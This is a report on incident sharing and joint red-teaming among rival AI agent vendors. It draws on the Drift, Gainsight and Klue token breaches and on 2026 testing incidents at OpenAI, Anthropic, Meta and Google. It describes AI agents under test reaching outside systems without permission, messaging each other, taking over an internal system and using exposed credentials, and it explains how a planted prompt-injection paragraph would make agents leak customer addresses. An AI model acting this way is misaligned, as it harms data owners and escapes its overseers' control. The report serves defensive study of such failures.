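# Incident Sharing and Joint Red-Teaming Among Competing Vendors of AI Agents That Use Shared Data

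## How rival vendors' AI agents come to depend on each other's security

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. Companies buy agents to answer customers, update records and write code, and one company may buy them from several competing vendors. An agent is of little use without the buyer's data, so rival vendors' agents end up reading, and sometimes changing, the same records. A security failure at one vendor can then expose the customers of the others. Vendors that practice incident sharing tell one another about such failures, and those that do joint red-teaming attack their agents together, with permission, to find weaknesses before an outsider does.

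Large companies have expanded their use of AI agents fastest. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted between 4 May and 8 June 2026. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 per cent reported scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. These figures rely on respondents' accounts of their own employers and don't measure how often rival vendors' agents use the same data.

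### One customer request, step by step

A hypothetical online furniture shop keeps its customer records in a database product rented from another company and has bought a helpdesk agent from vendor A. A customer writes that a sofa due on Tuesday has not arrived, and asks where it is and whether the shop will refund the delivery fee.

A's software puts this ticket in a prompt, along with A's standing instructions and a list of tools that the model may call. The prompt has no delivery date, so the model first outputs a request to look up the customer by email address. A's software turns that request into a query and sends it to the database company with an access token, a stored credential that lets an integration act in another system without a password. The shop's administrator granted this token months ago by clicking through a consent screen while installing A's product. The database company's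 server checks that the token is valid and covers customer records, then returns the record, which shows that the sofa is at a depot and will arrive on Friday. A's software adds the record to the prompt and runs the model again. The model may then call another tool, perhaps to ask a manager in the staff chat to approve the refund, or it may write the reply to the customer.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this cycle as a loop of planning, acting and observing, and counts a system as an agent only if it has the loop. The standing connection between A's agent and the database is an agent integration.

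Products on the market work much this way. Fin's *Salesforce integration* gives the company's customer-service agent live access to account records, contact details and the state of sales deals in Salesforce, which sells customer databases. Fin (2026) advertises a four-step set-up through OAuth, the standard method of issuing access tokens. Fin says the same agent can look up refunds and deliveries in the shop software Shopify and answer the customer directly. One answer can depend on several companies. In Jitterbit's *CRM Contact Agent*, a question typed into the chat product Slack triggers an account lookup in Salesforce and a call to a model hosted on Microsoft's cloud, and the workflow diagram includes a fourth outside service, the contact-data supplier ZoomInfo.

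### Three rivals and one client

Suppose the invented shop now uses agents from three competing vendors. Vendor A's agent answers the chat window on the website, and Vendor B's handles email complaints. Vendor C's agent serves trade buyers and came with a smaller retailer that the shop took over. All three agents hold tokens for the same customer database and the staff's team chat. Those records and messages are shared data, meaning that several vendors' agents can reach them at once. Each vendor has a contract with the shop but none with the other two.

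Fin already runs its agent on the helpdesk products of its competitors Zendesk, HubSpot, Freshdesk and Salesforce, as well as on Intercom, its own company's helpdesk brand. In June 2026, Kobie's *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn* reported a deal that puts a customer database and one of the agents that read it under one owner. A vendor's competitor may therefore also hold the records that the vendor's agent reads.

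Some parties can see much more than others. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems slipping out of control, points out, drawing partly on expert interviews, that one vendor's agent infrastructure may serve hundreds of clients that have each given it access to data. The vendor holds the combined monitoring data, while each client sees little more than a supplier of tools would. So if something goes wrong inside A, A has most of the evidence, the database company has a log of queries, and B and C have nothing. Reid and colleagues use the term federated governance for agents that several organisations run in a shared environment under agreed rules. The shop has only a limited form of this, because the database company can impose terms on everyone who connects, but no rule in the example obliges A to tell B anything.

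### How trouble at A reaches B and C

Suppose an attacker breaks into A's systems and copies the token for the shop's database. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on their use, defines as tokens that any party in possession of them can use. To the database company, the thief's queries look like they come from A's agent. The harm depends on how long the token lasts and how much it gives access to. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) found problems with both in A2A, a protocol through which agents communicate. A2A sets no strict expiry for tokens in sensitive operations, so a thief can store a leaked token and use it later, and its tokens tend to give agents more privileges than their work requires. Database integrations follow their own rules and may be more secure.

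The attacker now has the records that B's and C's agents handle, although neither vendor made a mistake and their software is intact. If an employee ever pasted a key for B's product into a ticket or the team chat, the attacker can use it to enter B's system directly. A token with write access would let the attacker change the delivery addresses that C's agent relies on. The shop, unsure which integration leaked, may disconnect all three.

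An outsider can attack an agent without stealing anything, by planting text in data the agent reads that makes it follow the outsider's instructions. This is called prompt injection. For example, the outsider opens an ordinary ticket with A and includes a paragraph telling whatever agent reads it to look up the last fifty customers and put their addresses in the reply. The attack can succeed because A's instructions and the outsider's words reach the model in the same prompt, and the model may fail to tell them apart. A's agent saves the ticket to the customer record. The next morning the outsider emails a complaint, B's agent opens the record, and the paragraph enters B's prompt too. A few days later, C's agent retrieves the paragraph in a search for overdue orders.

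Researchers demonstrated this kind of attack in 2025 with a flaw known as EchoLeak. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how an email with hidden instructions could lead Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Such an attack uses the agent's own access, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that injection also enables the theft of credentials and the removal of data through legitimate tools. If the shop revokes A's token, it locks out the thief, but B and C can still read an injected paragraph with their own valid tokens.

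Data can also leak through the team chat without an attacker. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a finance chief's agent that answers questions in a chat channel. The agent can see salaries because the finance chief can, and it may disclose them to channel members who aren't allowed to see them. In the shop's chat, anything B's agent posts by mistake becomes input for A's and C's agents.

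### Incidents, near misses and traces

An incident is an event in which an agent or its integration caused unauthorised access, disclosure or other harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused such harm but did not, often because a safeguard worked. Suppose A's filter catches the planted paragraph and A's agent ignores it, which is a near miss for A. B has no such filter, so the same paragraph causes an incident there a day later, and only A could have warned B.

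Ezell and colleagues adopt the broader definitions of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. These cover injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legal rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. They also define a "hazard" as any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Under these definitions, A's overly broad token would be a hazard even before anyone stole it.

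To learn how the paragraph got past B's defences, an investigator needs the agent trace, the recorded sequence of an agent's prompts, tool calls and results. Ezell and colleagues propose that vendors also keep the model's written reasoning and the logs of the filters around it, with timestamps. Because these records contain customers' messages and the vendor's private instructions to its model, the paper proposes putting redacted extracts in incident reports and giving investigators complete logs on request. When the paper was written, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies, but stored nothing under agreements with some approved customers. If B asks A about a strange ticket after six weeks, the evidence may be gone. Public notices do not supply this evidence either. Those on EchoLeak described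 what happened but left out the details a rival vendor would need to understand why the agent complied.

Red-teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. A can plant a paragraph in a test ticket and watch its own agent, but it cannot assume it has the legal right to watch B's agent open the record that A's agent wrote. The danger in the example arises when the record passes between the two agents, so B has to agree to the test, and the shop and the database company probably do too.

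### Sharing, reporting and response

People use "incident sharing" for several activities that work differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, separates them along four dimensions in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026).

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
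|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a defined window | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among many parties | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

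In the shop's case, A's engineers respond by revoking the stolen token and checking what the thief read. A reports by notifying a data-protection authority before a legal deadline, and shares by sending B and C the planted paragraph, whether or not it did any harm. A's contract may also require it to tell the shop about a breach. That notice is important but fits none of the columns well, because the Frontier Model Forum defines reporting as formal notice to a government body or other authority, and a client is neither. The brief concerns the gravest risks of the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons. Applying it to helpdesk agents extends its scope, though its four dimensions do not depend on the type of harm.

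The Frontier Model Forum argues that near misses should be shared voluntarily, because a broad legal duty to report them would bury the serious cases and discourage early warnings. It also warns that firms would share less if taking part in an exchange triggered a duty to report. The Forum has a stake in this argument because it runs a voluntary exchange among its members and, according to its slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, has no role in mandatory reporting (Frontier Model Forum). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) leaves the choice between voluntary and mandatory reporting more open. It treats that choice as one of seven design decisions, along with others such as who receives reports, whether reporters stay anonymous and whether events that have not yet caused harm count, and compares how nine safety-critical reporting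 systems handled them.

### How far a warning may travel

A firm that warns a rival wants to control who else sees the warning. Security teams commonly label such messages using the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, now in version 2.0, which is maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The sender picks the label, and a recipient must get the sender's explicit permission to share the message more widely than the label allows.

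- **TLP:RED** is for the individual recipients only. If A warns B's security chief on a call under this label, the chief may not tell even a colleague.
- **TLP:AMBER** lets recipients inform people in their own organisation and its clients who need to know. The variant **TLP:AMBER+STRICT** leaves out the clients.
- **TLP:GREEN** allows circulation within a community, but not through publicly accessible channels. Where the sender has not defined the community, it means the cybersecurity and defence community.
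- **TLP:CLEAR** sets no limit on disclosure.

FIRST defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from an organisation, so a furniture shop that rents a helpdesk agent from B may not qualify. An AMBER warning from A might therefore leave B unsure whether it may alert the shop, whose data is at risk, unless A explicitly says so. An "organisation" can be as broad as the whole membership of an information-sharing body, so in a joint scheme AMBER+STRICT could still reach every competitor in it. Older documents should also be read with care, because the SANS Internet Storm Center notes that AMBER in the previous version covered only participants' organisations, as AMBER+STRICT does now, and that CLEAR was called WHITE.

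The labels govern the spread of information, and FIRST did not design them to handle licensing terms or encryption. The GREEN label alone does not stop B's sales staff from mentioning A's trouble to a prospective buyer in the same community. To prevent that, A needs a permitted-use limit, a contract term that restricts what a recipient may do with shared information. The Forum's members have one in their agreement. FIRST also optimised the labels for exchange between people and left their use in automated systems to the designers of those systems. If the shop's manager pastes A's AMBER warning into the team chat, three vendors' agents can read it, and copies may end up in three sets of traces.

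### Why firms keep quiet

Even with good labels, A may prefer to say nothing. The US Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, an economic analysis from June 2015, lists the usual reasons. Firms fear breaking privacy or antitrust law, and they expect to lose customers and see their share price fall. They also dislike giving competitors lessons that were expensive to learn, especially when those competitors can receive information without sharing any. The Frontier Model Forum adds the fear of regulatory penalties. The Congressional Research Service observes that firms with similar products and technology, as A, B and C are, stand to gain most from sharing but are also more likely to compete, and so may share less.

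Some of the fears about disclosure may be overblown. In the three months after the retailer Target disclosed its 2013 theft of payment-card data, its share price rose 19 per cent, more than those of the three competitors the Congressional Research Service compared it with. But one company's share price over one quarter is weak evidence about a small software vendor that depends on its customers' trust. AI companies nonetheless behave much as the older analysis would predict. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) reports that they often investigate AI security incidents internally and don't share what they learn.

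The harm falls on firms that keep running a flaw they could have corrected. After the Target theft, Home Depot suffered a similar attack, again through a vendor whose security had failed. The Congressional Research Service cites the case in arguing that firms share too little, but the broad outline of the Target theft had been widely discussed. Home Depot may have lacked the details, or it may have known enough and acted too slowly. An outline of A's trouble would not help B, which could search its own records for the planted paragraph only if A sent the actual wording.

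## The Salesloft Drift breach of 2025: one chat agent's tokens and hundreds of companies' data

In August 2025 attackers did to Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams, much what the thief does to vendor A in the furniture-shop example. Salesloft's product Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. The Record reports that Salesloft had bought the Drift business the year before. Sales teams want those conversations in their customer database, so buyers commonly connected Drift to Salesforce. Drift could also connect to Slack, Google's email service and Pardot, a Salesforce marketing product. Many of these connections used OAuth access tokens, which Drift stored in its own cloud environment.

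### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, and posted the firm's findings on its Trust Center page for security notices. According to Mandiant, the intrusion began on 22 March 2025, and the attackers had access until June to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service where companies store source code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They later entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and copied the tokens for customers' integrations. When CyberScoop covered these findings in September, Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

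*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group, describes how the attackers used the tokens to log in to customers' Salesforce databases between 8 and 18 August. They counted the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, exported large volumes of records, and then searched the stolen text for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake. Google judged that the attackers mainly wanted credentials, which would make the customer records partly a route into other systems.

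Cloudflare (2025), which sells network and security services and used Drift as a contact channel on its website, gives the fullest account from a victim. The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce database at 22:14 UTC on 12 August and listed what it contained. Over the next two days they studied the structure of the support cases, how staff handled them, and how many requests the database would accept. They came back on 16 August to count the cases. On 17 August they switched to a new network address, exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes, and deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

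Customers sometimes paste keys and logs into support tickets. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens, credentials that let programs use its services, in the stolen text. It replaced all of them and saw no suspicious use. The breach at Salesloft had exposed Cloudflare's data and, through it, data from Cloudflare's customers, who may never have heard of Drift.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, whereas Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) says that the data of "a small number of customers" may have been accessed. Nearly 40 companies, more than 20 of them security vendors, had come forward when CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* appeared. The figure of 700 is therefore best read as the number of organisations from which the attackers could have stolen data.

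### Who warned whom

On 20 August, two days after the last theft that Google reported, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token and the longer-lived refresh tokens that an integration exchanges for new access tokens. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, dates Salesloft's first public notice to the same day. Salesloft mentioned "a security issue in the Drift application" and asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. It did not mention stolen data or give indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as attackers' network addresses, that other firms can look for in their own logs. Cloudflare says it had no sign at that point that the notice might concern its own systems.

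Direct warnings followed over several days. Salesforce alerted the data-backup company Rubrik on 22 August, according to UpGuard, a firm that rates vendors' security. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare on 23 August, and Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, learned of the problem the same day. Zscaler, which competes with Cloudflare in network security, heard from Salesforce about a week after the theft had ended. Zscaler's security chief told CyberScoop that the company revoked its token at once, "even though it didn't really matter by that point".

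The public got usable details on 26 August, when Salesforce, Salesloft and Google all published them. The current lists of indicators from Salesloft and Google contain the same twenty network addresses. Salesloft also stated that it had notified all affected customers and that the incident had not affected customers without a Salesforce connection, but both statements turned out to be wrong. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attackers had also used tokens from Drift's email integration, on 9 August, to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in Drift as compromised. Elastic, a search-software company, had received no notice that it was affected, but it investigated anyway and found that the email integration had exposed one of its mailboxes.

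Salesforce cut its connection to Drift on 28 August and, later that day, its connections to Salesloft's other products, in which Salesloft had found no sign of misuse. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September. Salesforce restored the other products' connections on 7 September but not Drift's, and Salesloft brought Drift back online on 16 September. In hindsight, Salesloft's 20 August request that administrators reconnect Drift was risky, because those who did so gave new tokens to a product that, according to Mandiant's timeline, was compromised until 5 September. Salesloft's notices do not mention any theft of those newer tokens.

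In all these accounts, the warnings came from Salesloft, Salesforce or Google. No victim describes being warned by another, although several sell threat intelligence. Victims may have warned each other privately, since Google thanked unnamed "trusted partners" for their help.

### What the victims published

Tanium, which sells security and systems-management software, was among the companies that disclosed the breach quickly. In a 28 August post quoted by Cyber Daily, it said that the attackers had its credentials and might have reached its Salesforce data. The post was early enough to alert Tanium's customers but contained little that another security team could use.

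The competitors Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare both published accounts of the breach on 2 September. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) takes about a minute to read. It confirms the breach, names the kinds of data involved and says that the company was contacting a limited number of customers with more sensitive data at risk. It gives no dates for the theft and refers readers to Unit 42, the company's research arm, for technical detail. Cloudflare published a timeline with times to the second, the attackers' queries, an apology for its choice of tools and a page of advice. It notified its affected customers the same day, ten days after it first heard of the problem.

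Cloudflare's report added little to the public list of indicators. Both of its network addresses were already on Google's list, as were four of its five user-agent strings, the labels that programs send with their requests. The fifth came from TruffleHog, a tool that scans text for passwords and keys. It is a weak signal because Google had just advised the victims to run the same tool on their own data. Other defenders could learn more from the report's timeline, which showed that the attackers might spend days studying a database before taking anything, so an odd login without a large export was still worth investigating.

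Zscaler revealed its most useful lesson only in the interview with CyberScoop. It had stopped using Drift in July for reasons unrelated to security, but left the token active until the end of August to make sure nothing still relied on it. The attackers took customers' contact details, licensing information and the text of some support cases through this unused integration. Companies could check for the same mistake in an afternoon once they were told about it.

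### Why the stolen token failed at Okta

Okta, which sells login and identity services, was also a Drift customer, and the attackers had its token. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that they couldn't use it because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from a list of approved network addresses, and the attackers connected from somewhere else. Okta found that the failed attempts matched Google's indicators.

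The approved addresses for such a list were easy to find. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), Drift had published the address ranges that its servers used before the attack, and Salesforce lets customers restrict connections in this way. But Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that setting up the restrictions is manual work that can take days or weeks of testing, and many other products do not support them. Okta also recommends tying each token cryptographically to the program that requested it, so that a copy does not work on another machine. The attack tested the address restrictions but not this second measure, which Okta has a commercial interest in recommending because it sells products that provide it.

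Other companies escaped because they had less to steal. Sophos, another security vendor, used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, and Secureworks had shut down its Drift instance in April (Sophos, 2025).

### A stolen token is not a misbehaving agent

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Drift's language model did anything wrong. The attackers used Drift's credentials from their own computers and did not need to send the model a message, so a complete agent trace of Drift's conversations would probably have contained no evidence of the theft. The evidence was in Salesforce's logs. A red team that planted hostile text in Drift's chat window would also have missed the weakness the attackers exploited, which was in how Salesloft protected its code and stored tokens.

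In the same weeks, Salesforce was addressing the other kind of problem, prompt injection. Its *Security Advisories* list two changes, on 14 and 25 August, to Agentforce, its own line of AI agents. As what Salesforce described as a precaution, a person would have to confirm certain actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password, before the agent carried them out. This confirmation step would not have slowed anyone holding a Drift token, and Okta's address restrictions would not stop an agent that followed a planted instruction, because its requests would come from an approved address. Vendors that exchange warnings therefore need to say which kind of failure they have seen, since recipients have to look in different places and apply different fixes.

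### Gainsight and Klue

The same technique worked again within three months. From late October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, which makes software for managing relationships with existing customers, and used them to enter its customers' Salesforce databases. Okta says more than 200 organisations were affected. Okta was a Gainsight customer too, and says the same controls protected it. Gainsight had also published its IP address ranges in advance.

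In June 2026 attackers broke into Klue, which gives sales teams intelligence about their competitors. According to an account published by the security firm Huntress and summarised in Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026), the attackers entered on 11 June with a dormant credential that Klue had created for an abandoned prototype. They then altered Klue's software to collect customers' tokens for Salesforce, HubSpot, Slack, Google Drive and other services. The victims included several security firms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms via OAuth Tokens* names Huntress, Recorded Future, Jamf and Tanium, which had already lost credentials in the Drift breach.

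| | Drift, 2025 | Klue, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers enter the vendor's systems | 22 March | 11 June |
| Vendor detects the intrusion | 20 August | 12 June |
| First notice to customers | 20 August, without mention of stolen data | 13 June, without saying who was affected |
| Salesforce disables the connection | 28 August | 17 June |
| Indicators available to the public | 26 August | By 19 June |

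Klue noticed the intrusion within about a day, while Salesloft took about five months. This may be partly because Klue's intruders changed its running software and began stealing data at once. Infosecurity Magazine reports that ReliaQuest, a security firm that does not use Klue, spotted the suspicious activity first and told Klue. ReliaQuest monitors other companies' systems, which may be how it saw the attack. This is the clearest case in these breaches of a firm warning a vendor with which it had no contract.

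Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2026) announced the cut-off six days after the attackers entered Klue. Salesforce did not cut off Drift until 20 days after the thefts began, although it had helped revoke the tokens earlier.

Customers still had trouble learning whether they were affected. Huntress says that Klue's alert of 13 June did not identify the affected customers. Three days later some of its staff received extortion emails that gave the company 48 hours to respond. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) notes that Klue had been updating customers through its support centre, by email and in meetings, but published its own account only after security companies had published theirs. The SAFE proposal of August 2026 contains draft deadlines for such notices.

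### What an exchange could have delivered earlier

Even if the security vendors among Drift's customers had been running an incident-sharing exchange in August 2025, it could have done nothing before the thefts began, because the only evidence was at Salesloft, which had not yet found it.

During the thefts, Okta's logs recorded a short burst of connection attempts with a valid Drift token from unauthorized IP addresses, but Okta found them only when it searched the logs after hearing of the breach. If Okta had noticed the burst at the time and sent the addresses to its peers, Cloudflare might have had time to act, since the attackers first logged in there on 12 August and took the support cases only on the 17th. Okta's security chief suspects that a single script attacked all the targets at once. If so, a warning would have come too late for many companies, although Cloudflare's timeline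 suggests that the attackers worked more slowly against at least one target.

The case for an exchange is stronger for the six days after 20 August. By then the thefts had stopped, but victims did not know which of their passwords and keys the attackers held. Cloudflare widened its investigation on 25 August, after receiving more intelligence, and replaced the exposed tokens between the 26th and the 29th. If the twenty addresses had been shared on the 20th, Cloudflare could have started that work days sooner, and Elastic would have had a warning before the news became public. Cloudflare found no misuse of its tokens, so earlier sharing would have shortened its period of risk. Other victims may have lost more in those days, but this is not clear from the public accounts.

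It is also unclear whether Salesloft or Salesforce had the addresses on 20 August, or whether their lawyers would have let them share the list with competing customers. The most important missing date is when Salesforce's security staff first noticed the unusual queries. A prompt warning might have protected Cloudflare's support cases if they noticed on 13 August, but if they noticed on the 19th, it would only have given the victims a few more days to change their passwords.

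## The 2026 testing incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google: who told whom, and when

The public accounts of the Drift breach omit when Salesforce's staff first noticed something odd. The companies involved have published more dates of this kind for a group of failures in spring and summer 2026, when AI agents undergoing security tests at competing AI developers reached real organisations' systems without permission. These cases resemble the furniture shop less than Drift does, because none of the agents was serving a customer at the time. But the developers compete directly, and four of them used the same outside testing company, Irregular, whose position is roughly that of the shop's database provider.

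Most of the dates below come from the companies' own accounts. The dates for Meta and Google come from press reports of statements by the two companies and Irregular.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When the affected party heard | Public account | Days from developer learning to its public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | 1 |
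| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July for two; still trying to reach the third on 30 July | 30 July | 6 |
| OpenAI: a website, in an Irregular test | No date given | 29 July | No date given | 4 August | 6 |
| OpenAI: tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | From 25 July | 3 August | No date given | 4 August | 1 |
| Meta: one outside service | No date given | Late July | No date given | 5 August | 5 to 9 |
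| Google: three companies | May | Late July | No date given | 18 September | 49 to 53 |

Irregular says it told the developers in late July, and Anthropic says it alerted Irregular on 27 July, so Meta and Google probably heard between 27 and 31 July. The last column shows only how quickly each developer disclosed an incident after learning of it. Anthropic's earliest incident happened at least 88 days before Anthropic contacted the organisations, and Google's incidents became public 110 to 140 days after they happened.

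### How OpenAI found out it was the intruder

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes what happened next. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in one of its tests. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion, and had found an OpenAI hostname in its investigation.

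OpenAI and Hugging Face were therefore in contact three days before either knew that they were investigating the same event. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the hostname. If it was before 17 July, Hugging Face could have mentioned it on first contact, and OpenAI might have stopped its tests sooner. Companies that call a breached supplier usually want to know whether they are victims, and neither side had an obvious reason to ask whether the caller was the source of the breach.

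OpenAI had earlier chances to recognise the problem itself. Around 26 May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI took that system offline and reported a flaw in the underlying software to its maker, JFrog, on 6 July. It resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the compromise of Hugging Face began. OpenAI writes that the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent at the time to its incident response leaders. Sharing information with rivals could not have made up for this, because the people who had seen the signs had not yet convinced their own company that they mattered.

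Outside reviewers could not examine those decisions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. That week includes the breach but none of the three earlier warnings. On 9 September, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing and evidence that its agents' activity was wider than it had disclosed.

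By 28 July, OpenAI (2026) had found that its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and for a few more accounts in other tests. It said it would continue to notify the owners of those services directly, but gave no dates for the notices.

### One disclosure leads to the next

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to start its own search. On 23 July Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began to review 141,006 test runs. By 24 July it had found three incidents, all in test environments that Irregular ran. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything, so they would probably never have known without Anthropic's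 call. In its public post on 30 July, Anthropic urged other laboratories to do similar reviews.

By then Irregular had started warning its other clients. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that Irregular had told it on 29 July about an incident involving OpenAI's models. Irregular also mentioned related incidents at other laboratories. OpenAI's own announcement had led, eight days later, to this warning about a separate incident that OpenAI had not known about. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Meta also learned of its case from Irregular. Meta promised a full retrospective but named neither the model nor the company the model had reached. *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meta blamed the incident on a mistake by its evaluation partner.

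None of these accounts describes one laboratory privately warning another, though the laboratories may have done so without mentioning it. In the published record, Anthropic learned of the problem from OpenAI's public disclosure and told Irregular, which told the other laboratories. Irregular told OpenAI one day before publication, and it could tell each client which of that client's models was involved, information that a rival's blog post could not provide.

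The longer delay came before anyone noticed the incidents. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April and Google's from May. If Anthropic or Irregular had spotted the April incident at the time, Irregular could have corrected its test environments before Google's model used them. Anthropic later conceded that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. Irregular reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps in, and that ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly everything in a test where the model is meant to attack something.

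Irregular and Anthropic also disagree about the scope of the fault. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says each of its three incidents arose in a different one. A client warned using Irregular's description might check only one test, whereas Anthropic's would lead it to check them all.

### Google's seven weeks

Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal reported the May incidents in September. NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks*, a syndicated report, quotes a Google security executive saying the company had made sure the three affected companies knew, and a spokesperson saying it had notified authorities. Reports differ slightly on why Google made no announcement. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*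 (2026), Google explained that its safety checks had worked as intended because the model stopped each time. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report that relays the Guardian, says Google saw no need for an announcement because the companies had suffered no damage.

On this reasoning the events were close to near misses, but the model's unauthorised access to three companies' systems is enough to make them incidents. Google has a fair defence, because by the end of July Irregular had fixed the fault and told its affected clients. A public statement would have given those rivals little to act on, but it would have been more useful to developers who use other testers and to anyone trying to judge how common such failures are.

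Irregular stayed publicly silent about Google's involvement. On 7 August, Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that a spokesperson had declined to say whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. By its own account, Irregular had already told Google. Later that month it published its findings and said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not confirm its involvement until weeks later. The same post also refers to only "some of the relevant parties". Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, but none of the companies has published the contract terms.

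In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, security specialists criticised Irregular's post. The post gives no dates or total number of incidents, and it treats the cases as "not materially separate" because they share a cause. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause does not make several incidents one. Irregular also wrote that models from different customers had targeted the same real domain. Adding up the organisations in each developer's disclosure could therefore count a victim twice. That victim may also have had agents from rival developers in its systems without being able to tell them apart.

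### A tester shared by rivals

Irregular, founded in 2023 and based in Tel Aviv, has roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. Few organisations do this kind of testing. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026), citing CNBC, names METR and Apollo Research as others capable of it, and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were still working with Irregular while they investigated. With so few testers to choose from, developers will often use the same one, and an error in its test environment can then affect all of them at once.

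Because Irregular worked for all four companies, it could check whether a fault that Anthropic reported had also affected OpenAI, Meta and Google, whereas Anthropic could search only its own runs. Irregular could also warn the others without any company having to approach a competitor. But the fault was Irregular's, so each warning meant admitting it to a paying client. A tester that reveals one client's trouble to another may also lose both as clients. Irregular still passed on the warnings within days, which suggests that these pressures don't rule out private warnings. They may have more effect on what a tester tells everyone else.

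The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests competing developers' models, had a similar problem around the same time. It detected unsanctioned activity on 28 July and stopped the affected tests, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, six days later. Irregular had reached OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. The Institute was better at informing the public. According to The Record, its report named the models, counted the incidents and gave the times of detection. OpenAI says that two of the 19 events involved its model and the rest involved another laboratory's. In one of those two, OpenAI's model used an access token that the other laboratory's agent had left exposed, a connection neither laboratory could have discovered from its own records alone.

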